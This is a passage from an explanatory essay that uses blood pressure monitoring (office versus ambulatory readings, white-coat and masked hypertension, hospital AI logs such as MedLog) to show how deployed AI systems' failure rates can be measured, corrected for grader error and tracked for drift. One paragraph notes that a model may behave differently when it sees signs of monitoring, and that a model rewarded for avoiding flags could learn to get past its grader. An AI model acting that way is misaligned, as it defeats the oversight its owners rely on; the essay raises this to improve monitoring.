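*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a protocol that gives hospitals a standard way to build such a list. MedLog creates a record each time a medical AI model runs. The record identifies the model version, the user and the patient, and includes the inputs, the outputs and any later outcome or feedback. The software writes the first part of the record before the model produces any output, so even failed runs appear in the log.

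A team can estimate how common a behaviour is by reading a random sample of conversations. Alarms, such as complaints or keyword filters, find more of the rare cases. A team needs both, but it has to treat the two sets separately when it calculates a rate. Suppose the assistant has 10,000 conversations in a week and an alarm picks out 100 of them. Staff read all 100 and find 50 in which the assistant invented a policy. They also read a random 200 of the other 9,900 and find two. The estimate for the week is 50 plus 1% of 9,900, or 149 conversations, which is about 1.5%. Pooling the two sets would give 52 out of 300, or 17%.

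A log that contains only alarms can't show, on its own, how often a model missed a patient who was getting worse. Noori and colleagues kept such a log in Ho Chi Minh City for a model that predicts severe tetanus from a pulse sensor. The software created a record only when the model's probability passed 50%. The 3,406 records can still help show how many alerts were false.

### How many readings make a valid recording

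Doctors have rules for how much data can be missing from an ambulatory recording. The European Society of Hypertension requires at least 20 waking and seven sleeping readings. *Nocturnal blood pressure is associated with sympathetic nerve activity*, a study of kidney patients, describes the hourly part of this requirement. *Ambulatory monitoring demonstrates an acute association*, a study of cookstove fumes in Ghana, uses the looser rule of an international research database. *Nighttime Systolic Blood Pressure and Cardiovascular and All-Cause Mortality*, a study of dialysis patients, limits the gaps between readings instead.

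| Rule | Waking readings | Sleeping readings | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Society of Hypertension | 20, and 2 an hour | 7, and 1 an hour | 70% of readings valid |
| Research database | 10 | 5 | – |
| Dialysis study | – | – | 70% of planned readings, no gap over 3 hours |

The percentage rule alone would let some poor recordings through. A common schedule takes a reading every 20 minutes for 16 hours by day and every 30 minutes for eight hours by night, for a total of 48 daytime and 16 nighttime readings. If every daytime reading succeeded and every nighttime reading failed, the recording would still have 75% of its planned readings.

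The shop could similarly require its weekly audit to include 200 graded conversations, with at least 30 from evenings and weekends and some from every day. It would also need to know why some gradings fail. If the grader can't process very long conversations, the missing 5% may contain most of the arguments.

Taking more readings within one day adds less than one might expect. Thomsen, Nyvad and colleagues (2023), in *High versus low measurement frequency during 24-h ambulatory blood pressure monitoring*, recorded 131 patients' blood pressure twice, a few days apart, once with hourly readings and once with two or three an hour. The average systolic pressure was 138.2 mm Hg with hourly readings and 137.5 with the more frequent ones. But a single patient's two averages could differ by about 15 mm Hg in either direction, and some of that difference must be real change from day to day.

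Finer blood pressure patterns repeat less well. In *Possibilities of Interpreting the Night-to-Day Ratio Specified by 24-Hour Blood Pressure Monitoring*, researchers classified people by how far their pressure falls at night. The classification from a single day matched the most common one over seven days only about 60% of the time. White-coat and masked hypertension are also unstable, so Stergiou, Palatini and colleagues (2021), in *2021 European Society of Hypertension practice guidelines*, recommend a second set of out-of-office readings before a doctor diagnoses either. An AI team with 1,000 gradings to use would usually learn more by spreading them over five weeks than by using them all in one day.

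### Correcting for an imperfect grader

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves alone. If *p* is the true rate of a behaviour, the rate of flags *q* is

*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts real cases and the second counts false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

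Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the grader flags 0.10% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.95%. The true rate is then 0.0005 / 0.7995, or about 0.063%. In a million outputs, about 625 would be real cases, of which the grader would catch 500 and miss 125. It would also flag about 500 of the remaining 999,375 outputs by mistake. Roughly half of the 1,000 flags would therefore be false, even though the grader wrongly flags only one harmless output in 2,000.

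The correction is extremely sensitive to the specificity. This table keeps the flag rate at 0.10% and the sensitivity at 80%.

| Specificity | True rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.113% | 10% |
| 99.95% | 0.063% | 50% |
| 99.92% | 0.025% | 80% |
| 99.90% | 0% | 100% |

A developer could truthfully describe all of these graders as at least 99.9% specific. Telling them apart would require people to label many outputs. Among 10,000 outputs that people had labelled harmless, a grader with 99.95% specificity would flag about five, but by chance the count could easily be two or nine.

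Having people read a random 200 of the 1,000 flags takes less work. If they agree with 100, the share of correct flags is 50%, give or take seven percentage points. Multiplying the flag rate by that share and dividing by the sensitivity gives the same 0.063% without estimating the specificity.

Sensitivity is harder to check, because the 125 missed cases are among 999,000 unflagged outputs, about one in every 8,000. A team can plant known cases to see how many the grader flags, but planted cases may be easier to spot than natural ones.

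False alarms cause the same trouble outside AI grading. *AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model that predicts which heart failure patients will return to hospital. The model had an acceptable AUC, a standard measure of the chance that it gives a random patient who returns a higher risk than a random patient who doesn't. But most patients it flagged as high-risk did not return. When an event is uncommon, a model can rank patients fairly well and still produce mostly false alarms.

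Checking whether an AI grader gives the same answers over several runs can't replace checking it against people. Noori and colleagues studied a language model that answered questions about sepsis patients' records for a quality report. Its repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, and 86.4% on whether the patient had an infection. Disagreement shows that some answers are wrong, but repeated runs can't reveal an error the model makes every time.

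The grader has to stay the same for rates to be comparable over time. In the worked example, a drop in specificity from 99.95% to 99.90% would raise the flag rate from 0.10% to 0.15% even if the system's behaviour stayed the same. If a team has to replace its grader, it can run the old and new ones on the same conversations for a few weeks and measure the difference.

### Telling a change from noise

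Dolin, Li and colleagues argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) that hospitals monitor their AI too casually. They cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. The review examined gaps in reporting, so some makers of the other tools may monitor them without having published a plan. IHI gives a similar account of hospital practice, reporting that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews.

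Dolin and colleagues want each check to be a formal test with a known rate of false alarms. If *M*<sub>0</sub> is the system's performance before release and *M*<sub>1</sub> its performance now, the test asks whether the data support

*M*<sub>0</sub> − *M*<sub>1</sub> > τ

where τ is the largest drop the owner will tolerate. Setting τ in advance matters because a very large sample can make a trivial change statistically significant.

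They also distinguish three ways the data can change. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each stays the same, as when more customers write in about disputed refunds. In label shift, the mix of right answers changes, as when a faulty product makes more claims valid. In concept drift, the right answer to the same question changes. If the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, an assistant that still promises 30 is wrong. A team can look for covariate shift without grading any answers, but detecting concept drift requires up-to-date labels, which are often expensive or late.

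The proposal covers models that predict a diagnosis or a risk, for example, and Dolin and colleagues leave language models for later work. But the basic tests are easy to apply to a rate measured by grading outputs. Suppose the shop's assistant normally invents a policy in 2% of conversations. A weekly audit of 200 conversations would then find four cases on average, and the owner would investigate whenever it found nine or more.

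| True rate | Chance of an alarm in a given week |
|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 2% |
| 3% | 15% |
| 6% | 85% |

A tripling would rarely go undetected for long, but a rise to 3% would be missed in most weeks. The 2% weekly chance of a false alarm adds up to about a 65% chance of at least one over a year. If the owner tracked 20 independent behaviours this way, about a third of weeks would have at least one false alarm.

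A running total makes small, lasting changes easier to catch. In the CUSUM (cumulative sum) method, the team subtracts the expected count and a small allowance from each week's count, then adds the result to the total, resetting the total to zero whenever it would go negative. With an allowance of one case and an alarm at eight, a rise to 3% adds an average of one case a week to the total and sets off the alarm after roughly two months. A rise to 6% sets it off in about two weeks.

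Noori and colleagues used CUSUM in Bern to track the gap between a model's AUC for men and for women. The CUSUM total briefly rose to 0.231, above the warning line of 0.225, and then fell back. They attributed this to small numbers of patients in individual periods. The warning line was also unreliable, because they set it from the variation between the first two of about six periods.

### What the hospital logs showed

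The Bern model, BEACON, estimates every five minutes whether an intensive-care patient's circulation or breathing is about to fail. In 114 days, MedLog collected 223,840 records on 212 patients. Noori and colleagues examined the records from the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, when the risk score should have been high. The score averaged 0.18 when the last laboratory test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

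The test measures lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Doctors order it when they are worried about a patient, so BEACON had apparently come to give higher risk scores to patients with a recent test. A doctor could therefore mistake a falling score for improvement when the only change was that the test result was older.

BEACON's developers had expected some effect of this kind. Before release, Hyland and colleagues resampled their test data to imitate regular measurements and reported that the effect was minor. But they had classed any time point with missing lactate or blood pressure as ambiguous and excluded it from both training and testing. The laboratory data were most out of date at those times, so the test left out most of the cases in which the fault occurs. The live figures come from one hospital and a few dozen patients whose circulation failed. Patients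 who go a day without a lactate test may also differ in other ways, so the age of the data may not explain the whole fall.

The log also showed a problem the hospital could fix straight away. Doctors had complained of alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of all logged alarms came in the first hour. Patients who later deteriorated had about the same alarm rate in that hour as patients who didn't, so the hospital stopped sending these alerts to doctors.

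BEACON may also influence the data it depends on. Within four hours of an alarm about circulation, 74% of patients had a lactate test, compared with 60% after randomly chosen times without an alarm. Perhaps the alarms prompted the tests, but doctors may have noticed the same deterioration themselves. Running the model silently for some patients and counting the tests that follow the hidden alarms would help to separate these explanations. If a doctor acts on an alarm and prevents the failure it predicted, the alarm can look false in the log.

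The largest log, from a New York model that predicted which patients would miss their appointments, covered 791,319 patients and about 2.9 million predictions. During severe weather, the share of missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points, and the model's AUC fell by as much as 0.084 from 0.646. The model had a larger problem with evening appointments, predicting that patients would miss 31.7% of them when they actually missed 58.5%. These appointments made up only 0.07% of the total, so a random sample of 3,000 predictions would have contained about two, and a team that wants to check a group this small has to sample it separately.

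### Claims that the data can't support

Data from real use can still lead to invalid conclusions. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that people often take monitoring data and use them for a different purpose, comparing systems. Their main example is self-driving cars. California made companies report how often their test cars disengaged, meaning the automated driving stopped and a person took over. A company that tests on quiet roads will tend to have fewer disengagements than one that tests in city traffic, even if its cars are worse. Federal crash reports have a similar weakness because they don't include the number of miles driven.

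Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they interpret such data. The contract, which is still only a concept, would state which ability the claim concerns, how many opportunities for failure there were, under what conditions, how events got into the data, and who controlled the evidence. Control of the evidence is a problem when the company supplying the data has an interest in the result. This was true of a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, which could compare their crash rates with those of human drivers because it had the company's mileage data. Lin and colleagues don't reject such studies, but they want open methods and independent replication where possible.

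The shop can reasonably use a count of complaints to notice a bad week. The count can't show that the assistant is safer than a competitor's, because the competitor's customers may complain less readily or ask easier questions. Even if the shop graded 10,400 randomly chosen conversations in a year and found no serious failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 3,500, assuming that the grader would have caught every case.

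Official incident reports can be even less informative. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines the FDA's database of adverse events for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the information was missing, and what remained was often vague or misleading. A low count in such a database could reflect either safe devices or poor reporting.

### Whether monitoring disturbs the thing it measures

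An ambulatory cuff squeezes the arm all night, and many patients dislike it. In *Effects of Ambulatory Blood Pressure Monitoring During Polysomnography on Sleep Indices*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) recorded the sleep of 72 healthy adults on two nights, one with a cuff and one without, in random order. On cuff nights, people spent more of their sleep in lighter stages and less in the deepest stage. Of 655 readings that began during sleep, 60.3% coincided with a brief arousal. People also stir without a cuff, and Kim and colleagues caution that the timing alone doesn't prove the cuff caused the arousals. Other studies conflict with theirs, including *Comparison of patients' acceptance of cuff-based vs wearable 24-hour ambulatory blood pressure*, which found that no device significantly disrupted sleep.

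Blood pressure normally falls during sleep, so a cuff that wakes people could make their night readings too high. Parati, Pengo and colleagues (2025), in *Nocturnal blood pressure*, consider this a real problem for individual patients, with unpredictable effects. The effect on averages seems small, as Thomsen and colleagues found no meaningful difference between frequent and hourly inflations. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because if each inflation briefly raised the pressure it was measuring, readings from both schedules would be too high by a similar amount.

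Comparing blood pressure on nights with and without a cuff requires an instrument other than the cuff. *Effect of Cuff Inflation on Blood Pressure, Arousals, Sleep Efficiency, and Desaturations* (Socrates, Krisai and colleagues, 2023) reports readings from a cuffless device used on 21 people. Their sleeping systolic pressure averaged 131 mm Hg both with and without the cuff. With so few people and such variable readings, the study could have missed an average effect of about 8 mm Hg in either direction.

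If the cuff disturbs a patient's sleep, the data might show an unusually small fall in pressure overnight, or a fall that grows on a second recording as the patient gets used to the cuff. Repeating the recording helps, and the hourly schedule is slightly less painful. Cuffless devices would remove the disturbance, but Parati and colleagues don't consider them accurate enough yet, partly because they tend to underestimate the fall at night.

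Logging a conversation adds nothing to the text that an AI model processes, so it can't disturb the model the way a cuff wakes a sleeping patient. A model can react only to signs of monitoring, for example if its instructions mention an audit or a filter blocks one of its actions. It may also have learned in training that companies read their logs. Williams and colleagues found GPT-5.2 writing about grading or oversight in 0.12% of real conversations. That share is too small to affect the rate of a common fault, but it could matter a great deal for misbehaviour that is equally rare.

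If monitoring did change a model's behaviour, flags might fall on the day the owner added a notice about auditing to its instructions, while complaints and deleted files continued as before. The owner could check by including the notice in a random half of conversations. A measure of harm that doesn't depend on the grader would also help. So would keeping the grader's verdicts out of training, because a model rewarded for avoiding flags may learn to get past the grader without giving up the behaviour.

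### Drift and missing traffic

The word "drift" covers several kinds of change that call for different responses.

| What changed | What the data look like | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The users or their questions | The overall rate moves, but the rate for each kind of question doesn't | Report each kind separately, and recalculate the total for a fixed mix |
| The model or its instructions | A step on the date of the change | Log every version, and run saved conversation openings through both |
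| The correct answers | Errors bunch in one topic after a change of policy | Update the grader's instructions and regrade recent conversations |
| The grader | Flags jump, and old conversations get different labels | Regrade a fixed set of old conversations regularly |
| The age of the inputs | Scores fall as the data get older | Log the age of each input, and mark or withhold stale scores |

These changes often happen together, because a new model may come with new instructions and attract new users. Comparing the weeks before and after a release can't separate their effects. The owner can instead leave a random 5% of users on the old version for a few weeks and compare the two groups, which will have the same season, news and mix of customers.

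Some traffic never reaches the log. The Bern trial excluded patients who had declined to let researchers use their data, and companies may promise business customers that nobody will read their conversations. A team can measure the gap by comparing the number of logged conversations with the number the system handled. If 20% are missing and the logged rate of a fault is 2%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%. Assuming that the fault is at most three times as common in private traffic lowers the upper limit to 2.8%, but the team can't confirm that assumption from the log. Business customers could run the same grader and send back only the counts, much as Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals pool results without sharing records.

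Other harms appear too late for the weekly graph. If customers take a month to find out that a refund the system promised doesn't exist, complaints about the latest four weeks will always be incomplete. The system will seem to have just improved, and the apparent improvement will disappear as more complaints come in. Counting only complaints made within a fixed period of each conversation, say 60 days, makes the weeks comparable, but each week's count then takes two months to complete. MedLog lets hospitals attach outcomes to old records for such comparisons, though Noori and colleagues acknowledge that a model's output is often only indirectly linked to what later happens to the patient.

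## Comparing the two readings and classifying the result

A doctor who has both an office reading and an ambulatory recording compares each with its own cut-off, which gives four possible results.

| Office | Outside the office | Name | What the doctor usually does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Normal blood pressure | Measures again at later check-ups |
| High | Normal | White-coat hypertension | Advises on lifestyle and keeps checking, mostly without drugs |
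| Normal | High | Masked hypertension | Treats according to the out-of-office pressure |
| High | High | Sustained hypertension | Advises on lifestyle and often prescribes drugs |

The white-coat row is the most disputed. According to the review *White-Coat Hypertension*, experts generally agree that these patients need closer follow-up and a healthier lifestyle, but they lack the evidence to agree on whether to prescribe drugs. One reason for caution comes from ELSA (the European Lacidipine Study on Atherosclerosis), a trial in which about 2,200 patients with hypertension took blood pressure drugs for four years. The drugs lowered office pressure almost as well in white-coat patients as in those with sustained hypertension. But the white-coat patients' 24-hour pressure showed no such fall, and it rose slightly between the first and last years of treatment. A doctor who saw only the office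 readings would have thought the drugs were working in these patients.

In masked hypertension the office reading is normal from the start, so it can't guide treatment. Kulkarni and colleagues advise doctors to use out-of-office targets instead. There is little trial evidence here too. When Asayama, Stolarz-Skrzypek and colleagues (2023) published *What did we learn from the International Databases on Ambulatory and Home Blood Pressure*, they were still waiting for the results of the first randomised trial of treatment, which had recruited its 320 patients in China by 2021.

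### How common each result is

How often each result occurs depends heavily on who is measured. *Epidemiology of Masked and White-Coat Hypertension* (Alwan, Pruijm and colleagues, 2014) reports on SKIPOGH, a study of families from the general Swiss population. *Hypertension types defined by clinic and ambulatory blood pressure* (Omboni, Aristizabal and colleagues, 2016) reports on ARTEMIS, a registry of patients at hypertension clinics in 27 countries.

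| Study | People | Normal in both | White-coat | Masked | Sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKIPOGH | 652 | 59.2% | 2.6% | 15.8% | 22.4% |
| ARTEMIS | 14,143 | 18% | 23% | 10% | 49% |

Masked hypertension was six times as common as white-coat hypertension in the Swiss sample, but less than half as common in the clinics. Most of this reversal comes from how patients reach a clinic. White-coat hypertension requires high office pressure, which 72% of the clinic patients had, compared with 15% of the Swiss participants.

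Among people with high office pressure, the white-coat share was about the same in both studies. It was 32% in the clinics and 29% among untreated Swiss participants, though the Swiss figure is only 17 people out of 58. (SKIPOGH counted everyone on blood pressure drugs as having sustained hypertension, whatever their readings.)

An AI company could accidentally create the same imbalance by examining real traffic only for systems that had done badly in tests. It would then find white-coat results but never masked ones.

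Referred patients don't always have white-coat hypertension more often than masked hypertension. *2018 Korean Society of Hypertension guidelines for the management of hypertension* (Kim, Ihm and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a registry of Korean referral centres, 14.9% of people who had ambulatory monitoring to diagnose hypertension had the white-coat type and 17.6% had the masked type. Omboni and colleagues also found masked hypertension more often in Asia, but it's unclear whether this is because of the patients or how doctors there choose whom to monitor.

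Age also affects the gap between the two readings and can reverse it. Asayama and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 11,500 untreated people. Daytime ambulatory pressure averaged about 5 or 6 mm Hg higher than office pressure in those under 50, but 13 mm Hg lower in those aged 70 or over. White-coat hypertension therefore became more common with age, affecting 2.2% of people aged 18 to 30 and 19.5% of the oldest group. Alwan and colleagues think their low white-coat figure is partly due to a fairly young sample. They also let people rest for ten minutes and discarded the first reading, which would have reduced the doctor's effect.

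### Where the cut-offs come from

By the British and Irish cut-offs, 135 is normal for an office reading but high for a 24-hour average. The 24-hour average is usually lower because it includes sleep and leaves out most of the clinic's effect on blood pressure. In IDACO, an international database of people who had both kinds of measurement, office pressure averaged 131.9/79.7 mm Hg and 24-hour pressure averaged 123.9/74.0 mm Hg.

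Researchers first set ambulatory cut-offs from the statistical distribution of readings, as Ohkubo (2007), in *Prognostic Significance of Variability in Ambulatory and Home Blood Pressure*, recounts. That method identifies unusual pressure, which isn't necessarily harmful pressure. The IDACO researchers used outcomes instead:

1. Measure people both ways, then follow them for years and record deaths, strokes and heart disease.
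2. Estimate the 10-year risk of such an event at an office pressure of 140/90, adjusting for other risk factors.
3. Find the ambulatory pressure that carries the same risk.
4. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the data, and round the result to a multiple of five.

The latest version of this analysis covered 11,152 people from 13 populations, 1,988 of whom had a cardiovascular event. An office pressure of 140/90 corresponded to 128.7/80.7 over 24 hours and 135.6/87.1 during the day, which the researchers rounded to 130/80 and 135/85.

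| Office | Daytime | 24-hour | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120/80 | 120/80 | 120/75 | 105/65 |
| 130/80 | 130/80 | 125/75 | 110/65 |
| 140/90 | 135/85 | 130/80 | 120/70 |
| 160/100 | 150/90 | 145/85 | 130/80 |

No fixed adjustment converts one column into another, because office and daytime values are the same at 120/80 but 10 mm Hg apart at 160/100. The values are also somewhat uncertain. An earlier analysis of the same database, *Diagnostic thresholds for ambulatory blood pressure monitoring based on 10-year cardiovascular risk* (2007), put the daytime cut-off at 140/85. Jones and colleagues warn that the data behind such equivalents come mainly from Europe, Australia and Asia, so the equivalents may not suit Americans.

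Risk rises smoothly with pressure and doesn't jump at any of these lines. Doctors need the lines to decide whom to treat, but committees can reasonably draw them elsewhere. *Prevalence of ambulatory blood pressure phenotypes* (2019) shows how much the choice matters by classifying the same treated patients under an older American guideline and the stricter one from 2017. Under the stricter guideline, the white-coat share rose from 1.4% to 5.2%, the masked share fell from 30.9% to 22.5%, and the share with high pressure in both settings rose from 17.2% to 40.0%.

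### A pass mark for a test is not a limit for use

People who set limits for AI systems can't apply a benchmark's pass mark to the failure rate in use, just as a doctor can't apply the office threshold of 140/90 to a 24-hour average. A system that fails on 2% of a set of difficult refund questions might fail in 0.1% of ordinary conversations, while another with the same score might fail in 6%.

To derive matching limits the way IDACO did, evaluators would need many systems, each with a test score, a rate in use and a record of the harm that followed. They have nothing like this yet. Sheahan and Carroll's comparison of everyday chat with invented scenarios covered 11 models and had no data on harm.

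A system's owner can instead set the limit for ordinary use directly from how much harm is tolerable. Suppose a service handles two million turns a year, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. If the owner can accept 200 events of a given kind a year, the limit is 10 events per 100,000 turns. The test then needs its own pass mark, which depends on how much harder the test is than ordinary use.

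### How long the labels last

ELSA's yearly measurements showed that patients often don't keep a white-coat or masked label from one year to the next. Mancia (2019), in *Limited reproducibility of MUCH and WUCH*, analysed 1,664 of the trial's patients. MUCH and WUCH stand for masked and white-coat uncontrolled hypertension, the names for these patterns in people already taking blood pressure drugs. After a year of treatment, 21.1% of patients had the masked pattern and 17.8% had the white-coat pattern. These shares stayed about the same in later years, but only about a third of the patients with either label still had it at the next measurement. The masked pattern persisted throughout treatment in 4.5% of patients, and the white-coat pattern in 6.2%.

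Assigning the labels at random each year in the same proportions would have left about a fifth of patients with the same label. The actual share was a third, which is not much higher.

Untreated patients also change categories when they are measured again. *Reproducibility and Predictive Value of White-Coat Hypertension in Young to Middle-Age Subjects* (Palatini, Mos and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,096 untreated Italians aged 18 to 45, all with high office pressure at the start. Of the 228 who began with white-coat hypertension, a third still had it three months later.

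Much of this can happen even if the patient doesn't change. The patient in the earlier example has a usual systolic pressure of 128 and office readings that average 142 in the long run. This patient does have white-coat hypertension by the British and Irish cut-offs, but each figure is only 2 mm Hg from its cut-off. The repeat measurements in the Italian study imply random scatter with a standard deviation of roughly 8 mm Hg for an office average and 6 for a 24-hour average. With that much scatter, the office average has a 60% chance of reaching 140, and the 24-hour average has a 63% chance of staying below 130. The white-coat label requires both, which happens 38% of the time if the errors are independent.

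| Result at the next measurement | Italian white-coat patients | Invented patient who never changes |
|---|---|---|
| White-coat | 33.3% | 38% |
| Normal in both | 31.6% | 25% |
| Sustained | 26.3% | 22% |
| Masked | 8.8% | 15% |

The two columns are close enough to suggest that misclassification near the cut-offs explains a large part of the turnover. Some patients do change, since white-coat labels in the Spanish registry were much more likely to persist over a month than over 11 months.

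In ELSA, labels were more stable for patients who were high in both settings or normal in both than for patients whose readings disagreed. Many patients whose readings agree are far from both cut-offs, whereas those whose readings disagree are often close to at least one. In SKIPOGH, 41% of people with masked hypertension had an office pressure just below the cut-off, compared with 8% of those who were normal in both settings.

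### Regression to the mean

When researchers select people for an extreme reading, the next reading tends to be closer to the average, because part of the first one was luck. If the group's average is μ, a person's first reading is *x*, and repeat readings have correlation *r*, the expected second reading is

μ + *r*(*x* − μ)

as long as the group's average and spread stay the same. With an average of 130 and a correlation of 0.7, people who first read 150 will average 144 the next time. No treatment or change of habits is needed.

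The Italian patients were all selected for high office readings. Over three months, their average office systolic pressure fell from 145.8 to 140.5 mm Hg, while their 24-hour average barely changed, from 131.1 to 130.6. Palatini and colleagues think the patients were getting used to the clinic. This is plausible, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because selecting patients for high office pressure mainly inflates the first office reading. It could also help explain why 24-hour pressure crept up in ELSA's white-coat patients, who needed a low first 24-hour reading to be classified as white-coat.

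Measuring twice before applying a label reduces both problems. In the Italian study, people classified as having white-coat hypertension at both measurements developed hypertension needing drugs at 1.5 times the rate of people with normal pressure. Being classified that way only once didn't significantly predict this outcome. But the researchers defined the outcome by office pressure, so people with two high office readings were already partway to meeting the definition.

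AI developers face regression to the mean whenever they choose a system by its test score. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true rate of 10 events per 100,000 turns, and tests each one on 100,000 turns. The best version will typically show four or five events by luck. After release, its observed rate will return to about 10, and the result will look masked even though the model behaves the same in both settings. The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen version again on new prompts and using only the second score for the comparison.

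### Two invented systems

The following figures are made up. They give the rate of some harmful behaviour per 100,000 turns, with 95% intervals in brackets. Each system has 100,000 graded turns from adversarial tests, in which testers try to cause failures, and 300,000 graded turns from real use.

| System (invented) | Adversarial tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 (29–54) | 4 (2–7) |
| B | 3 (0.6–9) | 30 (24–37) |

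If the limit is 10 in both settings, A is a white-coat case and B is a masked case. Someone who saw only the test results would release B and hold back A.

But the limit of 10 was set for real use, and adversarial tests are meant to be harder. If the owner gave the tests a pass mark of 60, A would pass in both settings and lose its label, while B would still be masked. The pass mark doesn't affect the more useful finding that A's rate is ten times lower in use than in the tests and B's is ten times higher.

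B needs attention first. At two million turns a year, it would cause about 600 events instead of the permitted 200. Its owner should fix or restrict it, and add the failures found in real use to the tests that missed them.

A can stay in service, but like a patient with white-coat hypertension it needs follow-up, because its test result shows what could happen if more users start to push as hard as the testers did. If its developer trains it until it passes the tests, the outcome could be ELSA's problem, a better test reading with no improvement in use.

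### When a label is justified

Suppose a third invented system, C, has 30 events in 300,000 turns of real use. Its rate is 10 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 14. C's true rate could be well below the limit or well above it, so any label would be about as likely to be wrong as right.

More data will help only if C's true rate is some distance from the limit of 10. If its measured rate settled at 12, the whole interval would be above the limit after about 1.2 million graded turns. If its true rate is 10, no amount of data will put the interval reliably on one side of the limit.

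The interval of 7 to 14 also assumes that the failures are independent. If they came in threes, because a conversation that goes wrong tends to go wrong repeatedly, there would be only ten independent failures and the interval would widen to about 5 to 18. The interval also leaves out the grader's errors, and one false flag in every 10,000 harmless turns would reach the limit by itself.

A white-coat or masked label is justified when each reading's interval falls entirely on one side of that reading's limit, and the owner set both limits before seeing the results. The two readings must also cover the same behaviour and model version, and the grader must be equally accurate in both settings. A second sample from a different period should give the same label, since Williams and colleagues found that rates can shift from week to week even when the model stays the same.

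A and B would qualify if a second sample agreed and the test's pass mark were 10 per 100,000. B might not qualify if the test were smaller. One event in 33,000 test turns is also a rate of about 3 per 100,000, but the interval would extend to roughly 17, which is above the pass mark, so nobody could say that B had passed.

If any of these conditions fails, the evaluator should report the two rates with their intervals and omit the label. The evaluator should report the rates even when a label is justified, because a system with 30 events per 100,000 turns and one with 3,000 can both be classified as masked.

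## Checking which reading predicts real outcomes

When an office reading and an ambulatory recording disagree, comparing the two can't show which one a doctor should believe. Doctors generally believe the ambulatory recording. It comes from ordinary life, but the stronger reason is that it predicted deaths better in studies that measured thousands of people both ways and followed them for years. Trusting deployment-like measurement of an AI system over a benchmark requires the same kind of evidence, and so far there is much less of it.

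### Deaths among 59,000 Spanish patients

In 2023 Natalie Staplin and colleagues published a study of 59,124 people. Doctors at 223 Spanish primary care centres had measured each participant's office and ambulatory blood pressure between 2004 and 2014, and the researchers used official records to find out who had died by the end of 2019. Over a median follow-up of 9.7 years, 7,174 people died, 2,361 of them from cardiovascular causes, according to *Ambulatory vs. Clinical BP*, the American College of Cardiology's summary of the study.

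The table gives hazard ratios for death from any cause. A hazard ratio of 1.41 means the death rate was 41% higher in people whose systolic pressure was one standard deviation higher, after the researchers adjusted for other differences between them.

| Systolic pressure | Hazard ratio | After adjusting for the other reading |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour average | 1.41 | 1.43 |
| Clinic | 1.18 | 1.04 |

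The second column is more informative because it shows what each reading adds to the other. The 24-hour pressure added a great deal of information about a patient's risk of death beyond the clinic reading, but the clinic reading added almost nothing once the 24-hour pressure was known.

These figures leave out the lowest fifth of the blood pressure scale. Some curves were J-shaped, with death rates rising again at the low end, perhaps because serious illness can lower blood pressure.

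The study became known for a simpler claim, the title of the UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *24-hour measurement of blood pressure five times more informative*. The exact figure is 4.79 for all deaths and 4.65 for cardiovascular deaths. Informativeness describes how much a reading helps a statistical model fit the pattern of deaths, so the figure doesn't mean that high ambulatory pressure is five times as dangerous. Informativeness grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which here gives a ratio of (0.344 / 0.166)², or about 4.3, close to the published figure. Night-time pressure was the most informative, at about six times the clinic reading and nearly twice the daytime average.

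Patients whose office and ambulatory readings disagree provide the most direct test, and among them the ambulatory reading better predicted death. People with masked hypertension, whose pressure is normal in the office but high outside it, had a 24% higher death rate than people with normal pressure in both settings. The increase was the same in people with sustained hypertension. People with white-coat hypertension, whose pressure is high only in the office, had no significant increase.

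Other studies have similar findings on masked hypertension but are less reassuring about white-coat hypertension. *Different phenotypes of hypertension and associated cardiovascular and all-cause mortality* (Tewari, Qidwai and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight studies that had used home or ambulatory monitoring. Compared with people with normal blood pressure, cardiovascular mortality was 2.05 times as high in masked hypertension and 2.42 times as high in sustained hypertension. In white-coat hypertension it was 1.18 times as high, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.42, so a modest increase is quite possible. The stated total of 15,327 participants is too high, because two of the eight studies followed the same 1,464 people in Ohasama and the total counts them twice.

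### A retracted paper from the same registry

An earlier paper on this question from the Spanish registry, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2018, gave much larger figures. Banegas, Ruilope and colleagues withdrew their paper in January 2020 because they had found inaccuracies in both the database and the analyses (*Retraction*, 2020).

The 2018 numbers were retracted and should not be used, but they are easy to pick up by accident because the 2018 and 2023 papers have almost identical titles. Articles and guidelines written between the two dates may also rely on them. The 2023 study is not an independent replication, because it draws on the same registry and was led by Bryan Williams, a London hypertension specialist who also co-wrote the 2018 paper and signed its retraction. This overlap is a good reason to look at data from elsewhere, though not to reject the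 newer results.

### What the extra reading adds

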